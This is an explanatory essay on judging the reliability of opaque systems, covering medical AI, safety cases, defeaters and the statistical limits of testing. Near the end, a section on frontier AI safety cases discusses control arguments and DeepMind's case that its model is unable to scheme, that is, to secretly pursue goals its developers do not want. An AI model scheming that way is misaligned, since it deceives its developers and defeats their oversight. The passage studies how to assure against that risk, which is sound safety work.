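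Research on "algorithm aversion" suggests that people often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. They are more likely to do so if they are experts, have seen it make a mistake, or find it opaque. If one system is right 95% of the time but doctors usually ignore it, and another is right 92% of the time and doctors use it well, the second could easily save more lives. Hatherley and colleagues note that this gives designers a reason to prefer interpretable systems even if the doctors' attitude is mere prejudice. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that accuracy and interpretability often do not conflict, especially for the structured data common in medicine. They conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy over interpretability may itself be a lethal prejudice.

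The two sides agree on more than their accusations suggest. London also wants trials that compare a system with standard care and measure the effects on patients. If doctors ignore an opaque system, such a trial will show that it does little good. The objection therefore counts against relying on a record of accuracy alone, but not against relying on a record of better health. The two sides disagree mostly about what to do until such trials have been done. In 2022, Hatherley and colleagues found little evidence that even the most accurate systems had benefited patients.

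### Reliable for which patients?

A patient wants to know whether the system is reliable in her case, but she belongs to many classes at once, such as the general population, residents of her district, women over seventy and people with a rare blood disorder. Hatherley (2025) argues in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that comparing a system with doctors may give a different result for each class, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one class over another.

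For example, suppose a system diagnoses 1,000 patients. It is right about 873 of the 900 without the blood disorder and 67 of the 100 with it. It is right 94% of the time overall, but only 67% of the time for patients who, like her, have the disorder. If her doctor is right 90% of the time with both groups, the doctor is more reliable for her even though the system is more reliable on average.

Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the generality problem. It affects process reliabilism as a whole, because any process belongs to many types with different success rates. In practice it seems sensible to use the narrowest class that is medically relevant and contains enough cases to judge by, though narrow classes often contain too few. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. He cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It reportedly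 did well in the United States, although some claims about it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, however, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnoses, so its record in the United States was not enough to justify relying on it there.

### When the system changes

Aspirin bought next year will be the same substance as aspirin bought today, but a diagnostic system may change in that time. Developers often retrain systems on new data to keep up with changes in patients and equipment. Retraining can make a system worse for some patients, or even for patients in general, and small changes to the training data can greatly alter its behaviour.

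Hatherley calls one result of this "update opacity". It occurs when experts who inspect a model cannot say why, in general, the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Suppose a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and history, and the system makes a diagnosis. After an update, it makes a completely different diagnosis for another patient who is the same in every relevant respect. The doctor cannot tell whether the update has corrected a mistake or introduced one. The same can happen at a single point in time if the doctor works at two hospitals that update their copies separately.

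Updates also disrupt what users have learned about when to rely on a system. Hatherley cites research in which people and a system together performed much worse after an update, and recovered only as the users got used to the new version. Developers could explain what has changed, or favour updates that keep the system's behaviour consistent, but Hatherley thinks each remedy has risks or limits. For instance, explanations of the change might be only approximate, and notes on every update could overwhelm a busy doctor.

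Human experts change their minds too, but a colleague can ask them why. Ferrario and colleagues reply that, under computational reliabilism, the management of updates can count as a reliability indicator. A hospital could keep track of versions, test each one and tell staff what has changed. This would largely resolve the worry about the record if testing keeps pace with the updates. If the new version does better on patients of the relevant kind, the doctor has reason to prefer its diagnosis without knowing why it changed. But a system that changes every other day may never stay the same long enough for anyone to establish its record.

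### When a reliable expert disagrees

The doctor may also disagree with the system. Computational reliabilism seems to imply that the doctor should follow whichever judgment is more reliable, but Hatherley objects that it is often unclear which is. The doctor also cannot question the system about its reasons, as they could a colleague.

Even if both success rates are known, the doctor still needs to know how often the system is right when the two disagree. Suppose the question has only two possible answers, the system is right in 95% of cases and the doctor in 90%, and the system's mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's. In 1,000 cases, on average, only the system will be right in 95 and only the doctor in 45. When they disagree, the system is therefore right in 95 of 140 cases, or about 68%. That is still a reason to side with the system, but a much weaker one than its 95% record suggests,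 and it may not be enough to justify a dangerous operation.

The doctor may have information that the system lacks, such as that the patient has just returned from a country where malaria is common. In that case the general success rates are a poor guide. A record of past disagreements would help more, especially if it included what kind of information the doctor had relied on. A hospital could compile this record without looking inside the system. If no such record exists, ordering another test will often be better than deferring to either.

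### The chain from institution to patient

Patients usually encounter these systems through a doctor, and some philosophers think that opacity damages the doctor-patient relationship. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, describe a chain of trust. Institutions must trust that they can use a system without lowering their standards, doctors must trust the system, and patients must trust doctors to interpret its outputs responsibly. They argue that opaque systems risk weakening this chain, because doctors need sufficient reason to believe that a system is trustworthy, and opacity undermines that reason. They think doctors and patients need not only high accuracy but also explanations that are faithful to how the system works and suited to their situation.

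The argument is right that a doctor needs a reason, but a good trial provides one even without an account of how the system works. A doctor who prescribes lithium can tell the patient how well it works, what the side effects are and when to stop taking it, but not exactly why it helps. Few patients would call this a breach of trust. They would have more cause to complain if the doctor could not say when the treatment tends to fail, or took no responsibility for prescribing it.

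Ferrario and colleagues offer a reliabilist account, on which a patient is justified in accepting a conclusion that a doctor reached with the system's help if the doctor and system together form a reliable process. This depends on the system's accuracy, the doctor's training, what happens when the two disagree, and whether the hospital monitors the results. A hospital can therefore test the process as a whole. However, the account covers only whether the patient should believe the conclusion, and a patient may want other things from a doctor.

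### Rare but serious errors

A success rate counts all errors equally. Humphreys argued that a single outrageous error can be reason enough to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, even if it barely changes the rate. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software had failed to convert a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity into a 16-bit one because the number was too large to fit. The module came from the Ariane 4, where it had worked well, so by a simple count of successes it was very reliable.

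Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) replies that such errors arise when reliability indicators are inadequate, incorrect or missing. A face-recognition system's good record on uncovered faces is inadequate once everybody wears a mask. Wu and Zhang relied on an incorrect indicator, since accuracy in matching faces could not establish anything about crime. The NarxCare system wrongly flagged a patient as a drug abuser because it counted her pets' prescriptions as hers, and nobody had used an indicator that would have caught the error.

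Durán also distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A serious error may be bad luck, and no reason to abandon the system, if it does not recur when the algorithm runs again under similar conditions. An error that does recur is probably systematic. A reviewer objected that nobody can rerun a rocket launch, and Durán agreed that cases like Ariane 5 need different treatment.

The reply helps explain errors after they happen, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to rely on a system today, because the missing indicator is much easier to name once the rocket has exploded. A success rate also doesn't measure how much harm the failures do. An error rate of one in 10,000 might be excellent for a program that sorts letters and unacceptable for one that controls aircraft.

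### Do the indicators require someone to look inside?

Durán suggests that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, would have detected the fault in the Ariane module. But verifiers need access to the code. Several of his other indicators also seem to require inside knowledge, such as those concerning the choice of architecture and how developers turned scientific concepts into code. Even the reliability of a microscope, his own comparison, rests partly on the laws of optics that its makers used to design it. Users may be able to rely on a system without knowing how it works only because someone else has used that knowledge to build or check it.

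Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three related difficulties. The first is how the indicators of reliability justify trust in a particular result. The reused Ariane module illustrates this problem, since its good record did not make it reliable in the new rocket. The second is that internal features may be essential to any artefact's reliability. The third is that people who cannot see inside a system may be unable to tell why it went wrong. Ferrario and colleagues reply that access to internals is one of many contributors to reliability and often an optional one, and that monitoring and clear procedures for handling problems can make failures detectable from outside.

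Whether people need to understand how a system works probably depends on what else can reveal its errors. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, consider a case where nobody can observe the right answer directly. The Event Horizon Telescope combines signals from radio telescopes around the world, but its data are so sparse that many different images would fit them. Algorithms must use assumptions to fill the gaps. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can rely on opaque machine learning for this if other methods provide independent checks on the results, and that there is then little need to make it explainable.

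They are more worried about the simulations that astronomers use to interpret Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Modellers do not fully understand why these simulations succeed or fail, and machine learning that depends on them will inherit the problem. A drug trial can reveal that a treatment kills people even if nobody understands the drug. Without a comparable check on a system's results, someone has to examine how it produces them, or people have to accept that its reliability is uncertain.

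## How is a system shown to have no serious flaw?

Test results, inspections and a good record have to be combined to reach a verdict on a system, and Durán's list of reliability indicators gives no rule for doing so. Engineers in several industries combine such evidence in an assurance case. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). They spread to offshore oil after 1988, when an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Under the older approach, a company followed detailed rules that the authorities had written, often in response to earlier accidents. With a safety case, the company must instead argue that its own system is safe.

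No large software system is dependable in every respect, so nobody can show that one has no flaws. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) therefore recommends that developers state which properties they claim a system has, what they assume about its surroundings, and how dependable they claim it is.

### A small case for an infusion pump

Suppose a hospital is considering a new electric pump that feeds a strong painkiller into a patient's vein. An overdose could stop the patient's breathing. The manufacturer's top claim is that the pump will not give more than the prescribed dose. The setting is an adult ward where trained nurses enter the prescribed rate correctly and use approved syringes.

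The top claim is about the patient rather than the software because software can meet its requirements and still allow harm. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* illustrates this with an accident at Warsaw Airport in 1993. The software of an Airbus A320 was meant to prevent pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, so it allowed it only if the wheels were turning. On a wet runway the aircraft aquaplaned, the wheels did not turn, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. The software met its requirement, which wrongly assumed that the wheels would always turn on landing. Similarly, the pump's software could calculate every flow rate correctly while a faulty valve gave the patient an overdose.

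The manufacturer therefore breaks the top claim down into five smaller ones, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software never sets a rate above the one the nurse entered | Tests on a rig that measures the flow |
| The motor never runs faster than the software tells it to | Measurements at different temperatures and battery levels |
| The valve stops the fluid when the motor stops | Pressure tests on the valve |
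| Nothing else in the pump can cause an overdose | A study of possible hazards, and incident reports from older pumps |
| The pumps on the ward are the same as the ones tested | Factory and maintenance records |

The claims about the software, motor and valve, called subclaims, do not prove the top claim by themselves, because something else might cause an overdose or the ward might receive a different version of the pump. The remaining claims rule out these possibilities, and *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls them side conditions. They make the argument step deductive, meaning that if all five claims are true and the pump is used in its stated setting, the top claim must be true. Without them, the step would be inductive, and the subclaims would only make the top claim likely.

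Bloomfield and Rushby want argument steps to be deductive wherever possible. Anyone who doubts the conclusion of a deductive argument must doubt a particular claim in it, and so knows where to look. If engineers cannot yet support a side condition, they can still write it into the case as a reminder that something is missing.

### Two kinds of defeater

A critic of the case can look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. Bloomfield and Rushby call a defeater rebutting if it contradicts a claim and undercutting if it only weakens the evidence. A ward's report that the motor ran too fast on a low battery would be a rebutting defeater.

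Their example of undercutting concerns what is used to decide whether a test result is correct, which for the pump is the rig. Suppose engineers checked the rig only with the previous model, and the new pump can run at much lower rates. Nobody would know whether the rig measures those rates accurately, so the tests would not support the claim about the software at those rates.

The manufacturer could respond by checking the rig at low rates or withdrawing its claim about those rates. Other defeaters may require a change to the pump. For example, if nurses sometimes type 50 instead of 5.0, the case rests on a false assumption about how the pump is used, and the manufacturer might program the pump to refuse dangerous rates.

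Bloomfield and Rushby think a case justifies belief only if it is indefeasible, meaning that people have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Small doubts always remain, but somebody must have examined and consciously accepted them. A case fails if there may be doubts that nobody has noticed, or if somebody noticed a doubt and ignored it. Nobody can list the doubts they have not thought of, so in practice the standard probably has to mean that competent people searched hard for doubts and found no more.

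### Would a flawed system have passed too?

Evidence for a claim is weak if it would probably look the same even if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a report that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass 1,000 tests if its failures are ignored. A better report would say that the system passed 1,000 tests in a row and had no failures at any other time.

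They recommend thinking about the strength of evidence with a measure such as that of Kemeny and Oppenheim. If c is the claim and e the evidence, the measure is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to zero for evidence that hardly matters, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a sound pump passes an inspection with probability 0.95 and a flawed one with probability 0.10. The measure is then (0.95 − 0.10) / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 0.81. If the flawed pump passes with probability 0.90, the measure falls to (0.95 − 0.90) / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.03. A sound pump is equally likely to pass either inspection, but only passing the stricter one is strong evidence that the pump is sound.

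People's confidence after an inspection does not show how much the inspection added to it. A manager who was already 95% sure that the pump was sound should be only just over 95% sure after it passes the lenient inspection. If it had passed the stricter one, the manager should have been more than 99% sure.

Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend calculating these figures, because people would have to guess many of the probabilities. They think it is often enough to ask whether the evidence would be likely or unlikely if the claim were false.

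### Small doubts add up

A case can look strong at every point and still leave a lot of doubt overall. If the hospital is 95% confident in each of the five claims about the pump, and the claims are independent, its confidence that all five are true is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%. To be 95% confident overall, it would need to be about 99% confident in each claim. With 25 such claims, each at 95%, its overall confidence would be only about 28%.

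If the claims are not independent, the cautious method is to add the doubts. Five doubts of 5% make 25%, so the hospital can be at least 75% confident in the top claim.

The remaining doubt is the probability that at least one claim in the argument is false. Even if one is, overdoses might be very rare, so this is different from the probability that the pump will harm a particular patient. The manufacturer can also reduce the doubt by giving a second argument for the same claim. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%.

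### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Leaked or overflowing fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no fire suppression system. The Nimrod's safety case, completed by 2005, should have identified this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, available as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

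Some of the errors were very basic. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, the Nimrod case listed fire detection and suppression systems in the affected area that did not exist. It also described the hot pipe as used only during engine start, although crews routinely used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a fuel coupling leak at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the operational aircraft were having about one such leak every two weeks.

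The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the hot pipe was among them. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod later rated the fire risk as "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) added in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the safety case and very few people there knew it existed.

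Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weak evidence of current safety because the aircraft and their use had changed. BAE's predecessor had fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment only in about 1989, the RAF had started to use the aircraft more heavily, and the aircraft were ageing. The record also included leaks, which should have counted as a reason to doubt that the Nimrod was safe.

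Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when used properly. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. He also wanted the people who operate and maintain the aircraft to have a major role in writing them.

### Leveson's criticism

The engineer Nancy Leveson is more sceptical. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, many people proposed that American regulators require safety cases. Leveson examined the idea in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised her objections in a 2014 mailing-list post headed *NYTimes*.

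Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. Engineers who set out to argue that their system is safe will notice the evidence that it is, and she thinks reviewers have the same bias. She thought most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

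Leveson also doubts that regulators can judge the arguments. A European regulator once told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand, so they accepted the companies' probability calculations. When she asked how they could know the calculations were even reasonable, he had no answer. Good reviewers are also expensive. She reports that Norway had about 100 highly trained staff to regulate 105 offshore installations, whereas the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.

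Finally, she points out that few objective studies have compared safety cases with other kinds of regulation, and that civil aviation has an excellent safety record with prescriptive rules. She seems right about the shortage of studies, and the point applies to prescriptive rules as well. The comparison with aviation is less clear because, as the Military Aviation Authority observes, commercial aviation uses the principles of a safety case but divides the argument among the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline.

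Tracy White, who works with safety cases in a regulated industry, replied to Leveson in the same discussion that a company following prescriptive rules can say "it's safe because we did x,y,z" without explaining why those steps are enough. This reply is strongest for new technology, because Leveson prefers rules based on historical precedent and new technology has little of it. Somebody still has to judge whether the old rules suit the new system, and may be just as biased as someone writing a safety case.

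### Looking for defeaters on purpose

Bloomfield and Rushby counter confirmation bias by making the search for defeaters part of the work. Engineers record each doubt and what they did about it. They may also ask another team to write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. That team has an easier task because it needs only one strong defeater. For the pump, the team might spend a week on the ward watching what nurses do when a battery runs low.

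Defeaters are often poorly documented. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain that some defeaters in the literature are so vague that they amount to "Unless it doesn't work". They surveyed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, and designed a standard card for recording what it threatens, why it matters, who found it, when and where it arises, and how engineers will deal with it.

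One example is a drone that flies out of its operator's sight and combines radar, cameras and radio signals to detect other aircraft. The safety argument assumes that several sensors are more reliable than one. But when glare or clutter makes the sensors disagree, the drone may switch back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it. According to the card, this happened in 15% of test missions. The card lists a remedy, which is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but notes that it isn't available on every drone and that some risk of missing an aircraft remains.

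A card like this would help a reviewer who joined the project years later. But Gohar and colleagues have published only two case studies so far, and have not tested whether the cards make systems safer. They also warn of "defeater hacking", where a company tries to look thorough by listing many trivial defeaters while leaving out the serious ones. A record also doesn't help if nobody acts on it. The danger from the Nimrod's hot pipe was listed as an open hazard when the advisers approved the work.

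### Safety cases for frontier AI

AI developers and regulators have recently become interested in safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of argument. An inability argument is that a model cannot do serious harm even if someone tries to use it to do so. A control argument is that the model could do serious harm but safeguards prevent it, and a trustworthiness argument is that the model could do serious harm but will not.

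Barrett and colleagues examine an inability argument whose top claim is that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They illustrate it with part of a case about new types of cyberattack, which they do not present as a strong argument. In this sketch, the company would notice an attack and take the model offline within seven days. No new type of attack has ever cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, so an attack using the model would not either. They identify several defeaters, including that staff under pressure might not follow the emergency procedure and that the argument considers only financial harm. The step from past attacks to future ones seems especially weak, because attackers with a powerful AI model might do much more damage than those without one.

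They then calculate that to be 95% confident in a fragment with seven parts, one would need to be about 99.3% confident in each part. They think this would be very hard to achieve when the parts involve predictions. They propose having several language models estimate the probabilities, as panels of human experts sometimes do. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models could still agree on a wrong answer.

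Many safety engineers distrust such figures. Of 19 practitioners in interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 viewed numerical confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively. Barrett and colleagues conclude that putting a number on confidence is still useful, because it shows which doubts matter most and can lead to a better case.

Google DeepMind has published an inability case about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers do not want. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that DeepMind itself listed important defeaters but held that its case would remain good in the near future. DeepMind did not analyse how confident one needed to be in each claim. The external reviewers object that nobody can accept the remaining risks while some of the defeaters are unresolved. Bloomfield and Rushby's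 indefeasibility criterion requires much the same.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on DeepMind's case in an example about a company called RobotCorp. The example relies heavily on control, so many defeaters that would be fatal to an argument based only on inability are less damaging here. The top claim includes a target of 1 in 10,000, but one of the defeaters listed in the example is that nobody has derived this number or assessed how confident one should be in it.

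Estimating the probability of a disaster is a separate problem from judging how reliable that estimate is. Barrett and colleagues compare the second problem to judging a weather forecast. A forecaster may predict sunshine, but listeners also want to know how often the forecaster is right. Similarly, a claim that a disaster has a probability of 1 in 10,000 is not much use if there is a 20% chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong.

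### What a layperson can check

A good case should be much easier to check than to write. As a rule of thumb, the National Research Council suggests that reviewing a case should cost at most a tenth as much as constructing it. According to *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, a reviewer should not need expert knowledge of the particular system but can be expected to know software engineering. Most hospital managers don't know software engineering, so they could not review the pump's case properly, but they can still check several things.

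The manager can check whether the top claim and its setting match the hospital's plans. A case for using the pump on adult wards does not justify using it on newborn babies. The manager can also look for the assumptions and ask who is responsible for making them true. If the case assumes that nurses have had training, the hospital has to provide it.

The manager can also easily compare version numbers and dates. If the evidence is about an older model, or nobody has updated the case since the last software change, the manufacturer should explain why the evidence or case still applies. For each important piece of evidence, the manager can ask whether a flawed pump would have produced the same result. The manager may not be able to judge the answer fully, but an engineer who has never considered the question has probably not tested the pump very well.

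The list of defeaters is especially useful because it shows the manager which ones are still open, who accepted the remaining risk and why. A case with no defeaters is suspicious, since every complex system gives some grounds for doubt. The external reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend asking the developer to assess its confidence in the top claim, or at least to name the weakest parts of the case. A manager could ask the pump's manufacturer to do the same.

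People who work with the system can check whether the case describes it correctly. A nurse can tell the manager how staff really use the pump, and a technician can say how often the valves leak. Someone with no training in safety analysis could notice that the Nimrod had no fire suppression system next to the hot pipe.

Length and impressive diagrams are not good signs in a safety case. Haddon-Cave recommends that safety cases be succinct and easy to understand, and warns that people find "false comfort in complexity". But a short, clear case can also be wrong. If the rig gives false readings at low flow rates, the manager is unlikely to discover this by reading the case, and will need someone who knows how to test the rig.

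## How much can testing and outside scrutiny establish?

Suppose somebody has checked the hospital's test rig, and the pump then runs on it for 1,000 hours without a failure. The hospital has still learned little about how reliable the pump will be over the next few years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show why with a short calculation in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

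They assume that the system fails at random, at a constant but unknown rate λ, so its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). They then imagine an observer with no prior opinion, who treats every possible rate as equally likely. After t0 hours without a failure, this observer should think high rates less likely than low ones. Averaging the chance of survival over all the rates, weighted in this way, gives

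R = t0 / (t0 + t),

where R is the chance of surviving a further t hours. For the pump, t0 is 1,000. Its chance of surviving the next 100 hours is 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. For the next 1,000 hours it is 50%, and for the next 10,000 only 9%. An observer with no other evidence should always give even odds that the system will last as long again as it already has.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that such an observer is rather unrealistic. But the classical method, which needs no prior opinion, gives a similar result. If the true failure rate were r per hour, the chance of no failure in n hours would be e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. Being 95% confident that the rate is below r therefore requires about 3/r hours without a failure. The pump's 1,000 hours support a claim of no more than one failure in 333 hours.

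The rule requires three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years, for a limit of one failure in a billion hours. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years. The one-in-a-billion limit is commonly quoted for catastrophic failures in civil airliners, and it is not excessively strict. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft just meeting it would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

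### Finding and fixing faults

When a test reveals a fault, engineers normally fix it and continue testing. This makes the system more reliable, but more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system. After its 40th failure, it had run for 6,380 units of time and was expected to run for another 289 before failing again. After its 130th failure, it had run for 74,364 units, nearly 12 times as long, but its expected time to the next failure was 1,054 units, less than four times as long.

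Faults that cause frequent failures usually show up first, so engineers are left with the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Finding any one of them by testing would be mostly luck, but a system with thousands of them could still fail fairly often.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Strictly speaking, a changed program is a new program, and earlier tests are only indirect evidence about it. Littlewood and Strigini report that some large systems reached a point where another fix was as likely to do harm as good.

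### Evidence from before the test

Any confidence beyond what the hours of testing can justify must come from elsewhere, mainly from evidence about how people designed and built the system. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much this other evidence must contribute. Suppose a system needs an even chance of lasting a million hours, and it has run for 1,000 hours in testing without failing. In one of their examples, an observer who gives the system that 50% chance after the test must have given it about 46% beforehand, so the test added about four percentage points.

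Older kinds of engineering often have good evidence of this sort. A beam that has held 40 tonnes will almost certainly hold 30, so builders can make a beam stronger than necessary and be confident that it will hold ordinary loads. But a program that handles the inputs 30 and 40 correctly may still fail at 35, so it is hard to build a similar safety margin into software.

Software developers' past successes with a method give only limited confidence in their next product. If a method has produced n good products out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next will also be good is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, far below the confidence an airliner needs. The calculation also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a reliable way to measure similarity between programs. Formal proof can add more confidence if the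 specification is right.

Another idea is to have separate teams write two versions of a program, so that one can cover for the other. If each fails once in 1,000 uses, and the failures are independent, both will fail together only once in a million. Experiments have found a smaller benefit, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each version fails in a tenth of these and in no others. Each still fails once in 1,000 uses, but they fail together once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent.

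Aircraft and nuclear regulators have dealt with the problem differently. The aircraft software guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical target for software, on the grounds that no available method could establish such low error rates, and called for good practice instead. British nuclear guidelines at the time barred engineers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The rest of the plant then has to be safe enough with software that fails that often, and about 30,000 failure-free tests can support the claim that it fails no more often. The nuclear approach seems better where it is possible, because the safety of the plant then depends only on a claim that somebody can check.

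None of this rules out extremely reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But they argue that nobody could have known the switches were that reliable until they had been in use for a very long time.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian needs a probability for every possible failure rate to combine prior evidence with test results, and hardly anyone can justify that much detail. People who choose a convenient formula instead may add assumptions they have no evidence for. When tests produce few or no failures to correct these assumptions, they can determine the answer.

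Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the developers met their target. Infinitely many complete sets of prior probabilities are consistent with that statement, and the assessor claims only the most pessimistic conclusion that any of them leads to.

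Suppose an assessor of a reactor's emergency shutdown system is 90% confident, from its design and from similar systems, that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The assessor needs to be 95% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the tests produce no failures, the most pessimistic prior consistent with the assessor's initial confidence assigns 90% probability to a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000 and 10% to a rate just above one in 10,000. With this prior, about 8,300 failure-free tests are enough, compared with the 30,000 required by the classical method.

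The Bayesian 95% is the probability that the system is good enough, whereas the classical 95% means that an inadequate system would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. The reduction in tests depends entirely on the prior evidence. If the assessor had been only 50% confident at the start, the Bayesian method would have required about 33,000 tests. Someone who exaggerates the quality of the design will therefore stop testing too early, even if the rest of the calculation is cautious.

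Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that missing detail in the records can also make the method too optimistic. They consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows the car's planned move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but some logs may record only that it failed. The missing detail makes no difference if there have been no failures, but it can make an enormous difference after just one.

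In one of their examples, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who doesn't know which kind of mistake it was will ask for roughly ten billion more correct decisions before returning to 95% confidence, while one who does know will ask for about ten trillion. With weaker prior evidence, no number would be enough for the second assessor. A good monitor might hardly ever make that kind of mistake, in which case even one is strong evidence that this monitor is not good. The first assessor doesn't consider this possibility because they treat all failures alike.

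Salako and Muhammad also propose a remedy, in which the assessor repeats the calculation for every combination of failures that the log allows and uses the lowest result. Better still, whoever keeps the log can record the type of each failure, which requires no understanding of the monitor's internals.

### How many miles must a self-driving car drive?

Self-driving cars are a good test of these ideas because they have now driven so many miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles it would take to compare them with human drivers. Human drivers in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the classical rule, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take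 about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even good cars will probably be involved in some deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed for two more realistic aims. All the figures are for 95% confidence.

| Aim | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries | Miles for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
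| Measure the rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as for human drivers | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In 2016, "Driving to Safety" could call it impossible to drive enough miles to establish how often self-driving cars are in fatal crashes, since Google's test cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles by themselves. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It estimates that they were in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

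This is strong evidence about injuries. The mileage is well above the 161 million in the table, and the difference from human drivers is much larger than 20%. According to Waymo's published figures through March 2026, its cars were in about three crashes causing serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 50. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that a federal regulator requires, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

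The evidence about deaths is much weaker, and another five million miles would not change that. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with those causing serious injury, and it considered the 221 million miles it had driven by March 2026 too few for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes alone. Fewer serious crashes probably mean fewer deaths too, since many fatal crashes have the same causes. Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulations, its system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these results depend on assumptions about what everyone involved would have done.

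The 275 million miles must also be free of deaths, and somebody has to decide which deaths count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car struck him and he hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Few people would call this a failure of the Waymo, but the company's crash statistics include crashes regardless of fault. An assessor should choose a rule before looking at the results, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason to leave out an awkward case.

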